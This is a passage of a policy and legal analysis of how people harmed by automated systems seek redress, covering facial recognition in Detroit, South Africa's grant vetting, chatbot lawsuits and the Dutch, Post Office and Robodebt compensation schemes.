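In negotiations, the city agreed to stop the covert observation and to limit what it shared with schools. It also said its current practice already differed from the documents the coalition had obtained, and offered to write new ones. Negotiators were working on the wording of a settlement when the mayor, whose approval had seemed certain, refused to approve it, saying the city had done nothing unlawful.

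The coalition first wanted to sue, but the talks had weakened its case. The city had changed its policies on two of the disputed practices and had used the algorithm only temporarily. A judge might find too little left to rule on, and a defeat could make similar programmes look legitimate elsewhere. The coalition decided not to sue and instead publicised the mayor's position and the city's changes.

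The young people gained new rules on observation and data sharing, though these may have changed little if the city was right about its current practice. The city conceded the points about its future conduct but did not give the people already harmed money or an acknowledgement. Bits of Freedom itself says that without a wider change of attitude, the concessions were little more than symbolic.

The advisory group clearly influenced the strategy, most visibly the choice of claimant, but its power over the final decision is less certain. Bits of Freedom says it changed course in the interest of the affected community, but doesn't say whether the group agreed. Caution was reasonable because a bad precedent would have hurt children in other cities, who had no say. Still, someone on the list might have preferred a small chance of hearing a judge condemn what the city did. A coalition that wants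 affected people to make that choice needs to agree at the outset who decides if their interests conflict with those of people outside the case.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

Robert Williams sued in his own name, so the decision to settle was his. In 2018 a thief stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case history by the American Civil Liberties Union, police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police for a facial recognition search. The search returned the photograph from Williams's expired driving licence as a possible match. Detectives then showed a photo line-up that included his picture to a security contractor, who had not been in the store and had only watched the same video. The contractor picked Williams, and a detective applied for an arrest warrant without telling the magistrate how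 weak this evidence was.

Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case. At first he wanted only an apology and a change of policy, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). When that failed, the ACLU and a University of Michigan law clinic sued on his behalf in April 2021. The parties settled in June 2024.

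Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. The other terms dealt with each stage at which his case had gone wrong. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) sets them out:

| Stage | New rule |
|---|---|
| Search | Analysts must record the quality of the picture, and how many other photos of the suspect were in the database but did not come up as a match |
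| Line-up | Police need independent evidence before holding one, may not reuse the photo that the software found, and must show photos one at a time |
| Warrant | A software match plus a witness's identification is never enough, and two supervisors must approve the detective's other evidence |
| Charges | Police must give the prosecutor the search records |
| Past cases | Police must audit every warrant since 2017 that relied on facial recognition, and tell the prosecutor if they had no other evidence |

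A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. During that time the police may not weaken these protections, and they must tell the ACLU of Michigan about any change before they adopt it.

Williams might have got less by winning at trial. Under *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, a person mistreated by the police generally can't get a court to order changes to their methods unless he shows that they are likely to do the same to him again. A jury could have awarded Williams money but could not have changed the line-up rules. A settlement can include whatever terms the two sides agree on, and the city had reason to avoid a trial because its own documents and witnesses had already disclosed so much.

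The police have since used the technology much less. They ran nine searches in 2025, down 91% from 2023, and only one produced a lead, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news organisation. The department credits the stricter policy, which is probably part of the explanation, but searches had already fallen to 28 in 2024, and the new rules took effect only in August of that year. The police chief had announced restrictions of his own in 2023, after officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed.

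The audit may be the part of the agreement that matters most to other people, since it could uncover wrongful convictions. The department confirmed that it had finished the audit but did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. Under the agreement, the results go to prosecutors rather than to the people convicted, who depend on a prosecutor to share the results with them.

Williams most wanted the police to stop using facial recognition, but Michigan Public reports that this demand made no progress. He could have refused the offer and held out for a ban, but a court was unlikely to order one. He told reporters he was mostly happy with the result.

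### Automated checks on a South African grant

In South Africa, automated vetting shut millions of people out of social grants. #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities around the right to social security, sued the minister of social development and the social security agency, SASSA, together with the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank. Some of the people shut out could belong to #PayTheGrants.

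The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without enough to live on. It paid R350 a month and now pays R370 (about $23). People could apply only online. SASSA's system checked their names against tax, student aid, unemployment insurance and population records, then checked with their banks how much money had come in that month. If the total exceeded R624, the system rejected the application. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit might be a temporary loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence.

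Around the time stricter rules took effect in April 2022, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The automated checks can't account for the whole drop, because the same rules also lowered the income limit, which the government later raised.

The case reached the High Court in Pretoria in October 2024 with sworn statements from 79 grant applicants, according to the Institute for Economic Justice. Judge Leonard Twala relied on the applicants' evidence that SASSA rejected people because their names appeared in a database, without checking whether the entry was right. The government had not contradicted this evidence, and both sides accepted that the databases were out of date.

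In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) declared both the database checks and the bank checks unconstitutional. He accepted that such a large programme ran a serious risk of abuse, but found that the government kept using checks it knew were inaccurate because they reduced the number of people it had to pay. SASSA itself had described the bank check as a "blunt instrument" in its reports.

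Twala ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and to consider new evidence on appeal. Income would include only regular money from work, business or investments and regular support that the applicant had a legal right to receive. The government had four months to produce plans to fix late payments and to raise both the grant and the income limit. The Institute for Economic Justice said, correctly, that it had won on every major issue, though Twala rejected its objection to two questions on the application form about how people supported themselves.

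The judgment required the government to send the applicants its plans, and allowed them to return to court if it carried out the plans badly. But the government did not have to write the plans with grant recipients. Twala was reluctant to intrude on the executive's powers, so he listed what ministers must consider, such as inflation and official poverty lines, and let them decide the amounts.

The government received leave to appeal, as GroundUp reported in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The applicants argued that a third of database checks wrongly excluded people and that 99% of appeals failed, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether online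 applications shut out people without phones or internet access, as Damons (2026) reports in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*.

The appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. The grant remains at R370, and about 8 million people receive it, far fewer than the 18.3 million who, on the High Court's figures, lack sufficient means. The government had asked Twala for about two years to comply. He refused because the case concerned people who did not know where their next meal would come from, but the appeal has since given the government almost that long.

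The case has also delayed a policy that could replace the grant. The department responsible says its plan for permanent basic income support is ready, but the Treasury insisted that it wait for the judgment (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). Ministers have extended the present grant to March 2028. The lawsuit isn't the only cause of the delay, because the Treasury also doubts that the country can afford a permanent scheme.

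### Bereaved families and chatbot companies

Some people go to court partly to get the law changed. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling let Garcia continue to argue that a chatbot is a product whose maker can be liable for a dangerous design.

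No court has yet decided whether that argument succeeds. As of 25 October 2026, none had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app company. Several families settled with Character.AI, and courts dismissed those cases in October 2026. The company declared bankruptcy the same month, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). In the United States, bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid claims must seek payment alongside its other creditors.

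OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faces many more cases. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a suit by a mother who alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints in one week in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), a campaigning legal group, announced three suits that week on behalf of families and people who say ChatGPT damaged their mental health. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* follows families to court in San Francisco, where it is still unclear whether the law can hold the company responsible.

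The states' lawsuits may put more pressure on OpenAI than any one family could, but the attorneys general control them and can settle for penalties and new safety features without a bereaved parent's consent.

The families have had quicker results from legislators. Garcia and Matthew Raine, whose family is suing OpenAI over his son's death, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. The following month, California enacted a law on companion chatbots that Garcia had campaigned for. Since 1 January 2026, operators have had to maintain procedures for dealing with suicidal messages. They must also regularly remind users they know are children that the chatbot is a machine. People injured by a violation can sue.

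The timing suggests that the families' testimony helped, though legislators had been considering the bill for months and other groups had lobbied for it. Parents also had no control over the final text. Some child-safety organisations withdrew their support because they thought late amendments had weakened the bill, but Garcia continued to back it.

### Survivors of sexual deepfakes

Teenagers did much to bring about the Take It Down Act, a US federal law on intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. In 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used software to turn ordinary photographs of her into nude images and shared them. Her mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office stepped in. Cruz co-sponsored the bill, Berry and Francesca Mani, a New Jersey student with a similar experience,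 campaigned for it, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The Act immediately made it a federal crime to publish such images and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to take down an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

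The 48-hour rule directly addresses what had gone wrong for Berry. A survivor can use it without hiring a lawyer or finding out who made the image. But if a platform ignores her, the Act doesn't let her sue it, so she must rely on the agency to act. In January 2026, the Senate passed a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims claim damages from people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them.

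Survivors' advocates did not all support the Act. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, founded by a survivor of image-based abuse, welcomed the new crime but opposed the removal process, arguing that it was open to abuse and might harm victims. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline would remove lawful material without checking it. Supporters could answer that each extra day lets an image spread further. A penalty for knowingly false requests would have addressed part of the objection without slowing removal.

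### When the data belong to someone else

Data protection law works best for people like Berry, who could point to a picture of herself, because it gives rights to "data subjects", the identifiable people whom the data concern. The welfare claimant is also a data subject, since the office attached another woman's wages to her file. Other people are harmed by systems that hold no data about them.

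The campaign group Connected by Data commissioned AWO, a law firm and consultancy, to find out what British law offers people harmed by algorithms. *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights* (Tennison, 2024) presents the three scenarios AWO examined. In the first, a police force uses old crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers return to neighbourhoods they already police heavily and stop and search more people there. If a resident they stop has never appeared in those records, she has no right to see or correct the data the force used to send officers to her street.

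The second is a train company that uses past sales to raise prices at busy times, and the third is a social media company that wrongly removes LGBTQ+ or non-English posts. In both cases, each person loses very little. A passenger who pays £4 too much won't hire a lawyer, and a reader can't easily complain about a post she never saw. Tennison draws on the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who describes a threshold problem, where the individual harm is too small to support a claim, and a knowledge gap, where no one person can see that the harm is part of a pattern.

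Equality, consumer and public law can help in some of these situations, but AWO found gaps before, during and after a system's use. Tennison identifies three changes that existing legal frameworks could accommodate soon. Organisations would have to assess a system's effects on communities and consult the people affected, including people whose data the system doesn't use. Groups would be able to seek redress together for harms too small to pursue alone. Organisations would also have to disclose more about their systems and how those systems affect society.

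Tennison asks whether collective rights might undermine individual rights or create unjust groupings. Some residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood may want more patrols. If the law let "the community" consent to the software, those residents could agree to it on behalf of the neighbours whom officers stop most often. A collective right to demand an independent review carries less of this risk, because it commits nobody to the result.

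### What EU law now offers

The European Union has recently added to the rights that a harmed person can use. The claimant's office is British, but someone in Amsterdam or Madrid with the same problem could look to these rules:

| Law | What a person can do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | See the data an organisation holds about her, have errors corrected and, for many significant decisions made entirely by machine, ask for a human to intervene | 25 May 2018 |
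| AI Act, Article 85 | Complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator for AI products, that someone has broken the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain its role in a decision that significantly affects her | 2 August 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive (2024) | Claim compensation from the maker of a defective product, including software, without proving that the maker was careless | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

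Pi and Proctor note that the first draft of the AI Act had neither Article 85 nor Article 86, and that legislators added them after critics complained that the draft lacked a way to seek redress. Both articles are still fairly weak. Under Article 85, an authority must take a complaint into account but doesn't have to compensate the person who made it. Article 86 provides an explanation of a decision, which may help the person affected challenge it elsewhere but doesn't reverse it.

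The Act also covers only AI. Its high-risk list includes systems that decide whether to grant or reclaim public benefits, but its definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A program that matches wage records by name, or rejects anyone whose bank deposits exceed a fixed limit, could do great damage without giving anyone a right to an explanation under Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the main requirements for systems on the high-risk list, to December 2027 at the latest. Even if Article 86 takes effect on schedule, this delay would weaken it in practice, because an office may be able to explain little about a system that its supplier has not yet had to document.

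The new Product Liability Directive does more to help claimants prove their case. If a person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These provisions could help a family in a case like Garcia's, since the Directive covers death and medically recognised psychological injury. The 1985 rules still apply to products already on the market by 9 December 2026.

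The Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on its own. It therefore wouldn't cover a wrongful benefit debt, a job application unfairly rejected by software or a place on the Top400, unless they also caused a kind of injury it does cover. The Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in other claims about AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

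## Compensation schemes after mass harm and who designs them

When one fault harms thousands of people, most of them will never sue, and if they all did, courts would need years to hear the cases one by one. Governments therefore set up redress schemes, which are administrative programmes that assess and pay many similar claims outside the ordinary courts. Someone has to decide who qualifies, what counts as proof and how much each loss is worth. In recent scandals in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia, the organisation that caused the harm, or the government behind it, at first made most of those decisions.

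### Three scandals and three kinds of system

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded back everything they had received. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, with nationality among its inputs, and officials checked the ones that scored high. Officials, not the model, made the accusations, and under a harsh reading of the law, small paperwork mistakes led to demands for the full amount.

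Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months without work and truthfully reported no income, would appear to have earned A$500 in each of those later fortnights. The government then billed her for the supposed overpayment.

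Horizon was accounting software that recorded transactions in British post offices, and it did not make predictions or score people. Because of bugs, it showed cash shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made the postmasters who ran the branches cover these shortfalls, and prosecuted hundreds of them.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69,577 applied, 43,753 recognised as victims | More than 13,300 paid | About 433,000 wrongly billed, of whom 381,000 had paid |
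| Money | At least €30,000 each, with an average basic award of €40,418 | £1,666 million in total | A$751 million wrongly collected, plus settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million |
| Position at | 31 December 2025 | 31 July 2026 | September 2025 |

The Dutch figures come from the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The British figures come from *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The Robodebt figures come from the Federal Court's 2021 judgment on the first settlement and the government's announcement of the second.

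All three have been slow. By December 2021, 49,491 Dutch parents had applied, and the agency running the scheme had completed full assessments for 5,333. It took until the end of 2025 to finish almost all the rest, and thousands of parents are still claiming for losses that the basic award did not cover.

### Taking a scheme apart

Suppose a welfare office finds that its matching software has confused 50,000 people with someone else, and sets up a compensation scheme for them. It first has to decide who can claim. If it accepts claims only from people who received a debt letter, it leaves out a partner who borrowed money to pay the debt.

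Deadlines also leave people out. The first scheme for postmasters opened in May 2020 and originally closed that November, according to *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). The Post Office had 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and has received 12,192 eligible late claims since. If the Post Office had enforced the first deadline, it would have turned away more than four-fifths of the people who eventually claimed.

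*Compensation schemes are vital when the state fails*, published in November 2026 by the heads of Britain's National Audit Office and its Public Service Ombudsman, suggests that some people don't claim because they don't know they qualify, others because the process is too hard, and others because they don't trust the institution. The piece draws on an event for people who run schemes and people who represent victims, and reports strong agreement there that victims should help design and deliver schemes. Early on, claimants could tell the office running a scheme which groups its definition of eligibility misses and whom those groups would trust.

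The office's first check of a case may also be wrong. The Dutch agency began with a quick check, followed by a full assessment in which staff searched its systems year by year and asked for the parent's account. The quick check missed about 14,740 of the parents eventually recognised as victims, a third of the total. The Ministerie van Financiën says the full assessment found them because staff had more time and information and gave parents more room to tell their story.

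Postmasters bore the burden of proof and had to produce evidence of losses from decades earlier, as Hyde (2026) recounts in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*. The Post Office had often been the only party with full records. The National Audit Office piece recommends that public bodies share what they already hold, with safeguards, so that nobody has to retell a painful experience or supply a document the state has on file. Claimants would probably go further and have the office handling the claim accept a plausible account unless its own records contradict it. This would make fraud easier, but it would also shift the work of checking to the party that holds the records.

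Some Dutch parents suspect that the benefits agency once labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence, a label that blocked them from repaying in instalments. They still can't prove it without the agency's data. In November 2026 the country's highest administrative court ordered the agency to disclose more information when it refuses such parents a payment, according to Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (2026).

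Then the scheme has to value the loss. The basic Dutch award includes 25% of the amount the parent was wrongly denied, for financial damage, and €500 for each half-year the problem lasted, for distress. A parent who lost €20,000 and waited ten years for a decision would get €5,000 for financial damage and €10,000 for distress. The state raises any total below €30,000 to that amount. The formula is easy to check, but a parent who lost her home gets the same €500 per half-year for distress as one who only slept badly. Claimants are likely to ask for compensation for losses that officials overlook, such as a child's interrupted education or a business that never recovered.

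Legal advice affects every later step, because a claimant who can't tell whether an offer is fair can't really choose whether to accept it. Hyde reports that postmasters in the first scheme initially had no funded advice on whether their offers were fair. Dutch parents have had free lawyers in many procedures, but the government has cut this back. Parents who need a lawyer when seeking help from their municipality must now pay for one, according to Binnenlands Bestuur's *Toeslagenouder die bij gemeente aanklopt moet advocaat zelf betalen* (2026). According to the National Audit Office piece, a scheme will always have more resources than the individual and should do all it can to narrow the gap. The most obvious way to do that is to pay for a lawyer the claimant chooses, though this also tends to lengthen the process.

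Claimants need to see how the office calculated their offer and be able to challenge it. By the end of 2025, Dutch parents and others had lodged 19,903 objections, and the agency had dealt with 11,200. It fully or partly accepted 37% of the objections it ruled on. Nearly half of the finished cases ended without a decision, often because the parent and the agency had negotiated a settlement. The 37% error rate among objections does not show how many people accepted a wrong amount because they were tired of arguing.

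People need more than money. The National Audit Office piece lists acknowledgement, an apology, practical help, the return of rights or status, and confidence that the failure won't happen again. The theory of moral repair has a similar list. In the Dutch scheme, a personal caseworker writes down the parent's story, explains what went wrong in each year and apologises on behalf of the government. Municipalities offer wider support, and a separate programme deals with debts. Parents give their contact with caseworkers good ratings in satisfaction surveys. Claimants who help design this part of a scheme can decide who should apologise and whether they want to meet that person.

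### Parents who tell their own story

The Dutch case also includes a compensation route that victims helped to design. In 2021 parents and children worked with outside experts on a set of proposals. (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (2021) makes seven recommendations, including building listening into every process and organising recovery around people's lives. It also states that nobody has a mandate to speak for all 49,159 parents then registered, or for an estimated 95,000 children. The work led to a foundation, Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH), whose name plays on the Dutch words for "equal" and "dignified". Princess Laurentien of the Netherlands founded it, and Zahra Sebbar, one of the designers of the method, joined its supervisory board.

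Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH) handles claims for damage beyond the basic award. It matches each parent with a volunteer, called a listening writer, and tries to find someone who suits them. Over several conversations, the two write a "factual account" of who the parent was before the accusations, what happened, and where they want to go from here. If the parent wishes, an independent damage analyst uses the account to calculate compensation, according to SGH's website. The parent then decides whether to accept and, if so, signs a settlement with the state.

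This approach starts with claimants' accounts of their lives, from which the analyst identifies their losses. An ordinary claim form instead starts with the categories of loss the scheme will pay for, and claimants must fit their experiences into them. Someone who would never have thought to list a failed marriage or an abandoned degree on a form may mention it in the third conversation.

According to Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel's *Leermonitor* (2026), 2,880 parents had finished the process and signed by 31 July 2026, 6,181 were still in it, 275 had left, and 55 had reached the end but not signed. Of those still in the process, the largest group, 2,016 parents, were writing their accounts. Few parents reject the result, though after so many years some may sign mainly to be done with it.

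Utrecht University published a study of the method in August 2026. According to a summary by Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (2026), parents felt heard, seen and financially compensated, but there was still a long way to go. The finding is encouraging, but parents choose this route, and those who want to talk about their lives are more likely to do so. It may not suit someone who would rather submit receipts.

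Payments through SGH have also been higher. In a record published by Officiële bekendmakingen, members of parliament cited an average of €72,937 through SGH, against €26,000 through a government committee that assessed parents' actual damage. The two routes had different rules and may have attracted parents with different losses, so the storytelling should not be credited with the whole difference. The government has since closed the committee's queue and opened its own route, MijnHerstel ("My Recovery"). According to a ministerial letter to the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, SGH and MijnHerstel use the same framework of fixed sums, so the choice between them is now mostly about process. Since July 2026 parents can also ask the government for an individual calculation.

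SGH and the ministry disagree about what makes a payment legitimate. According to Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel, the ministry wants to be able to explain each payment by checking it, whereas SGH works mainly from trust. The method has cost more than planned, which SGH board member Dirk Kiers attributes partly to the number of documents the ministry wants as proof of damage. If he is right, parents tell their story and then have to prove it anyway, and the public pays for both. But the ministry has to account for very large sums, and it can't show a parliamentary committee that a payment was correct with only a parent's story.

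The other dispute is over pace. In September 2026 the minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, said SGH was completing about 300 claims a month. She said it needed to reach at least 675 to give every parent entitled to extra compensation a proposal by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). At 300 a month, SGH would need more than 20 months to get through the parents already in the process in July, without counting anyone new. Parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claim, according to Moinat's parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

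Palmen announced a taskforce and deadlines, and SGH replied in a statement headed "Recovery can't be forced". That objection is fair for a parent who is in the middle of describing the worst years of her life, but less so for one who has waited six months for a first conversation. SGH had certified 7,589 volunteers by July, more than the number of parents in the process, so a shortage of listeners is unlikely to be the main cause of the delays. Offering shorter accounts to parents who want them and reducing the number of documents for everyone might save more time than setting a deadline.

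Even a scheme that victims helped to design has left some of them out. Children of affected parents get a payment of their own, but it is small and doesn't depend on what they lost. Many took out student loans because their parents had no money. The government says parents can claim for these debts, but SGH says its model doesn't include them, and the Dutch children's Ombudsman (2026) found that such claims fall far short of the real damage. Money paid to parents also might not reach their children, because the scandal has badly damaged many families and some parents have died.

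In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm that one parent's children had suffered. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in parliament, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. Young people had taken part in the design work from the start and influenced how the state listens to families, but they needed a judge to establish what it owed them.

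### The postmasters' route to payment

British postmasters had to win in court before anyone offered them a compensation scheme. A group of 555, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office, which settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million. Days later the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. According to Hyde, the costs of the case took about £46 million of the settlement, leaving around £21,000 for each claimant. Members of the Post Office's legal team had talked about reducing the group's size and wearing it down.

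The settlement also kept the 555 out of the compensation scheme that opened five months later for other postmasters. For a time, the people who had exposed the fault stood to receive less than those who came after them. The government later set up a separate scheme for the 555. There are now four main schemes, and secondary accounts often confuse them. Hyde, for example, wrongly describes the Horizon Shortfall Scheme as the one for people with quashed convictions.

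| Scheme | Who it is for | Who runs it | Claims settled by 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme (HSS) | Current and former postmasters who believe earlier versions of Horizon caused them shortfalls | Post Office | 12,260 of 14,609 |
| HSS Appeals | HSS claimants who dispute the outcome | Business department | 26 of 120 complete claims |
| Group Litigation Order (GLO) Scheme | The 492 members of the court case who had no conviction | Business department | 457 of 492 |
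| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | People whose Horizon convictions Parliament or the courts have overturned | Business department | 505 of 535 |

Post Office's *Horizon Shortfall Scheme* gives the eligibility rule for the HSS and states that the scheme closed to new applications on 31 January 2026. Postmasters who lost money through Capture, a different accounting program, have a separate scheme, which had paid more than £8.5 million by the end of July, according to *Post Office Capture financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

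Claimants had little say in how the first schemes worked. Jo Hamilton, who was wrongly convicted, told MPs she had to justify every detail and felt like a criminal all over again. By March 2025 the legal costs of administering the schemes had reached £98.8 million. In July 2025 a minister admitted that the process had been widely seen as too slow, adversarial and legalistic.

The government appointed an advisory board on Horizon compensation. Its original members were two parliamentarians who had campaigned for postmasters for years and two academics. None was a claimant. The board could publish advice but couldn't overrule anyone. In December 2023 it urged ministers to overturn the convictions all at once instead of making each postmaster appeal, and Parliament did so the following May. The board's advice was only part of the reason, since a television drama had turned the scandal into a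 national outrage in the meantime.

The public inquiry gave claimants a much larger audience. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, took evidence from postmasters and published his findings on redress in July 2025. He concluded that the Post Office and its lawyers had been too legalistic in assessing offers and had too often failed to give postmasters the benefit of the doubt. He said the Post Office could not blame its lawyers, because they had acted on its instructions. He recommended funded legal advice for people in the Horizon Shortfall Scheme, redress for close relatives, and a permanent public body to run future schemes.

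The government agreed to pay for the advice and to compensate relatives, which a charity founded by postmasters' children had campaigned for. By then the HSS had been open for more than five years, and thousands of people had settled without advice. The Post Office has since paid about £120 million to raise lower early settlements to the £75,000 that it later offered as a fixed sum.

Williams also asked the Post Office, the business department and Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, to publish a plan for restorative justice. They brought in the Restorative Justice Council, a charity, to ask postmasters what they needed. A restorative meeting may help a postmaster who wants to tell an executive what the accusation did to her children. However, it won't change her compensation offer, and she would be meeting the same organisations that commissioned the programme. The work began five years after the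 first scheme opened. If someone had asked the same questions in 2020, the answers could have influenced the claim forms.

The appeals scheme shows how performance against a target can look better than claimants' experience. The department aims to make a first offer to 90% of claimants within 40 working days, and it managed 88%. But it counts those days only from when it has all the information it requires. Of the 527 people or businesses that had passed the eligibility check, 120 had reached that point. Claimants would be more likely to count from the day they first asked for help.

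### What Robodebt's victims asked for

Robodebt never had a redress scheme of this kind. In early 2017, people who had received debt notices began publishing their stories online through a volunteer campaign called #NotMyDebt, and legal aid lawyers brought test cases. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund what it had collected, and most people did not need to apply. For someone owed a simple refund, automatic repayment was better than any claims process because the government already knew whom it had billed and how much they had paid.

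In 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs, without admitting liability. That averages less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid. Each person's share depended largely on how much they had paid and how long the government had kept it, so the compensation worked much like interest.

Group members could object before the Federal Court approved the deal, but they could not change its terms. Hundreds wrote to the court about hardship, shame at being branded welfare cheats, and suicides in their families. Many wanted compensation for that harm and someone held accountable for it. The judge, Bernard Murphy, acknowledged their distress in his judgment and called the affair a shameful chapter in the administration of the social security system. He still approved the settlement, because his task was to decide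 whether it was fair given the risk of losing at trial.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, met more of the victims' demands. Victims gave evidence, as did the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives, and ministers and senior officials had to answer questions in public. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme crude and cruel, and neither fair nor legal. Her 2023 report made 57 recommendations, including consulting advocacy groups before changing the benefits system and giving people a clear way to challenge automated decisions. She also referred some individuals to other authorities for possible action, but she kept the chapter naming them sealed, so victims could not see who they were.

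Holmes did not recommend a compensation scheme because she thought the harm varied too much from person to person and the money would be better spent on raising benefit rates. This transformative approach would have helped far more people than those billed under Robodebt. But the government was free to accept her view on compensation without raising benefits by the amount saved, and a person who had sold her car to pay a false debt would still not be compensated for losing it.

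Her report did help the victims. She wrote that the evidence appeared to include elements of misfeasance in public office (officials knowingly abusing their power). The lawyers from the first class action went back to court on that basis, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. If the 433,000 people billed shared it equally, each would get about A$1,100. The settlement came much closer to what the objectors had asked for in 2021, but it took four more years and depended on documents that only an inquiry with legal powers could obtain.

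### Speed, full loss and who runs the scheme

Many of the delays come from trying to work out precisely what each victim is owed. The Leiden law professor Ymre Schuurmans blames the slow Dutch payments mainly on complicated rules about who is entitled to what, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Dutch childcare benefits scandal* (2025). The figures support her view, since 26,532 of the 43,674 recognised parents whose basic cases were complete received no more than the minimum of €30,000. For about six in ten, the full assessment made no difference to the amount, though it did establish that some of them were victims. The state could have paid many people years earlier and kept the detailed assessments for the rest.

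A fixed sum can be paid quickly, but it gives some people more than they lost and those with the heaviest losses too little. The Dutch newspaper NRC has questioned whether the €30,000 payments were too generous in some cases. Suppose the welfare office offers everyone £4,000, and the claimant's losses, including an eviction, come to £9,000. She might get the full £9,000 by asking for an assessment, but if that takes two years and her rent is due on Friday, she will probably take the £4,000.

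A choice between a fixed sum and an assessment is therefore more useful to people who can afford to wait. In the HSS, more than 9,300 claimants have taken the fixed sum, roughly three-quarters of those who have settled. In the GLO scheme, only 158 of 457 took it. GLO claimants had funded lawyers and an organised group, which may have made them more willing to hold out, though many had probably also lost more. Interim payments make waiting easier. All 540 people who made interim claims in the convictions scheme have received or accepted a payment, and they could then argue for the rest without risking their homes.

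The organisation responsible for the harm has the records and can start a compensation scheme without the delay of handing the job to someone else. But claimants then have to ask the people who accused them for the benefit of the doubt, and the Post Office's record is a strong argument against this arrangement. The government made its business department responsible for claims from people whose convictions the courts had overturned. This puts some distance between claimants and the Post Office, although the government owns the Post Office and funds the compensation either way. The slower progress of the Horizon Shortfall Scheme (HSS) is not conclusive evidence against letting organisations run their own schemes, because the HSS has also had to deal with thousands of late claims.

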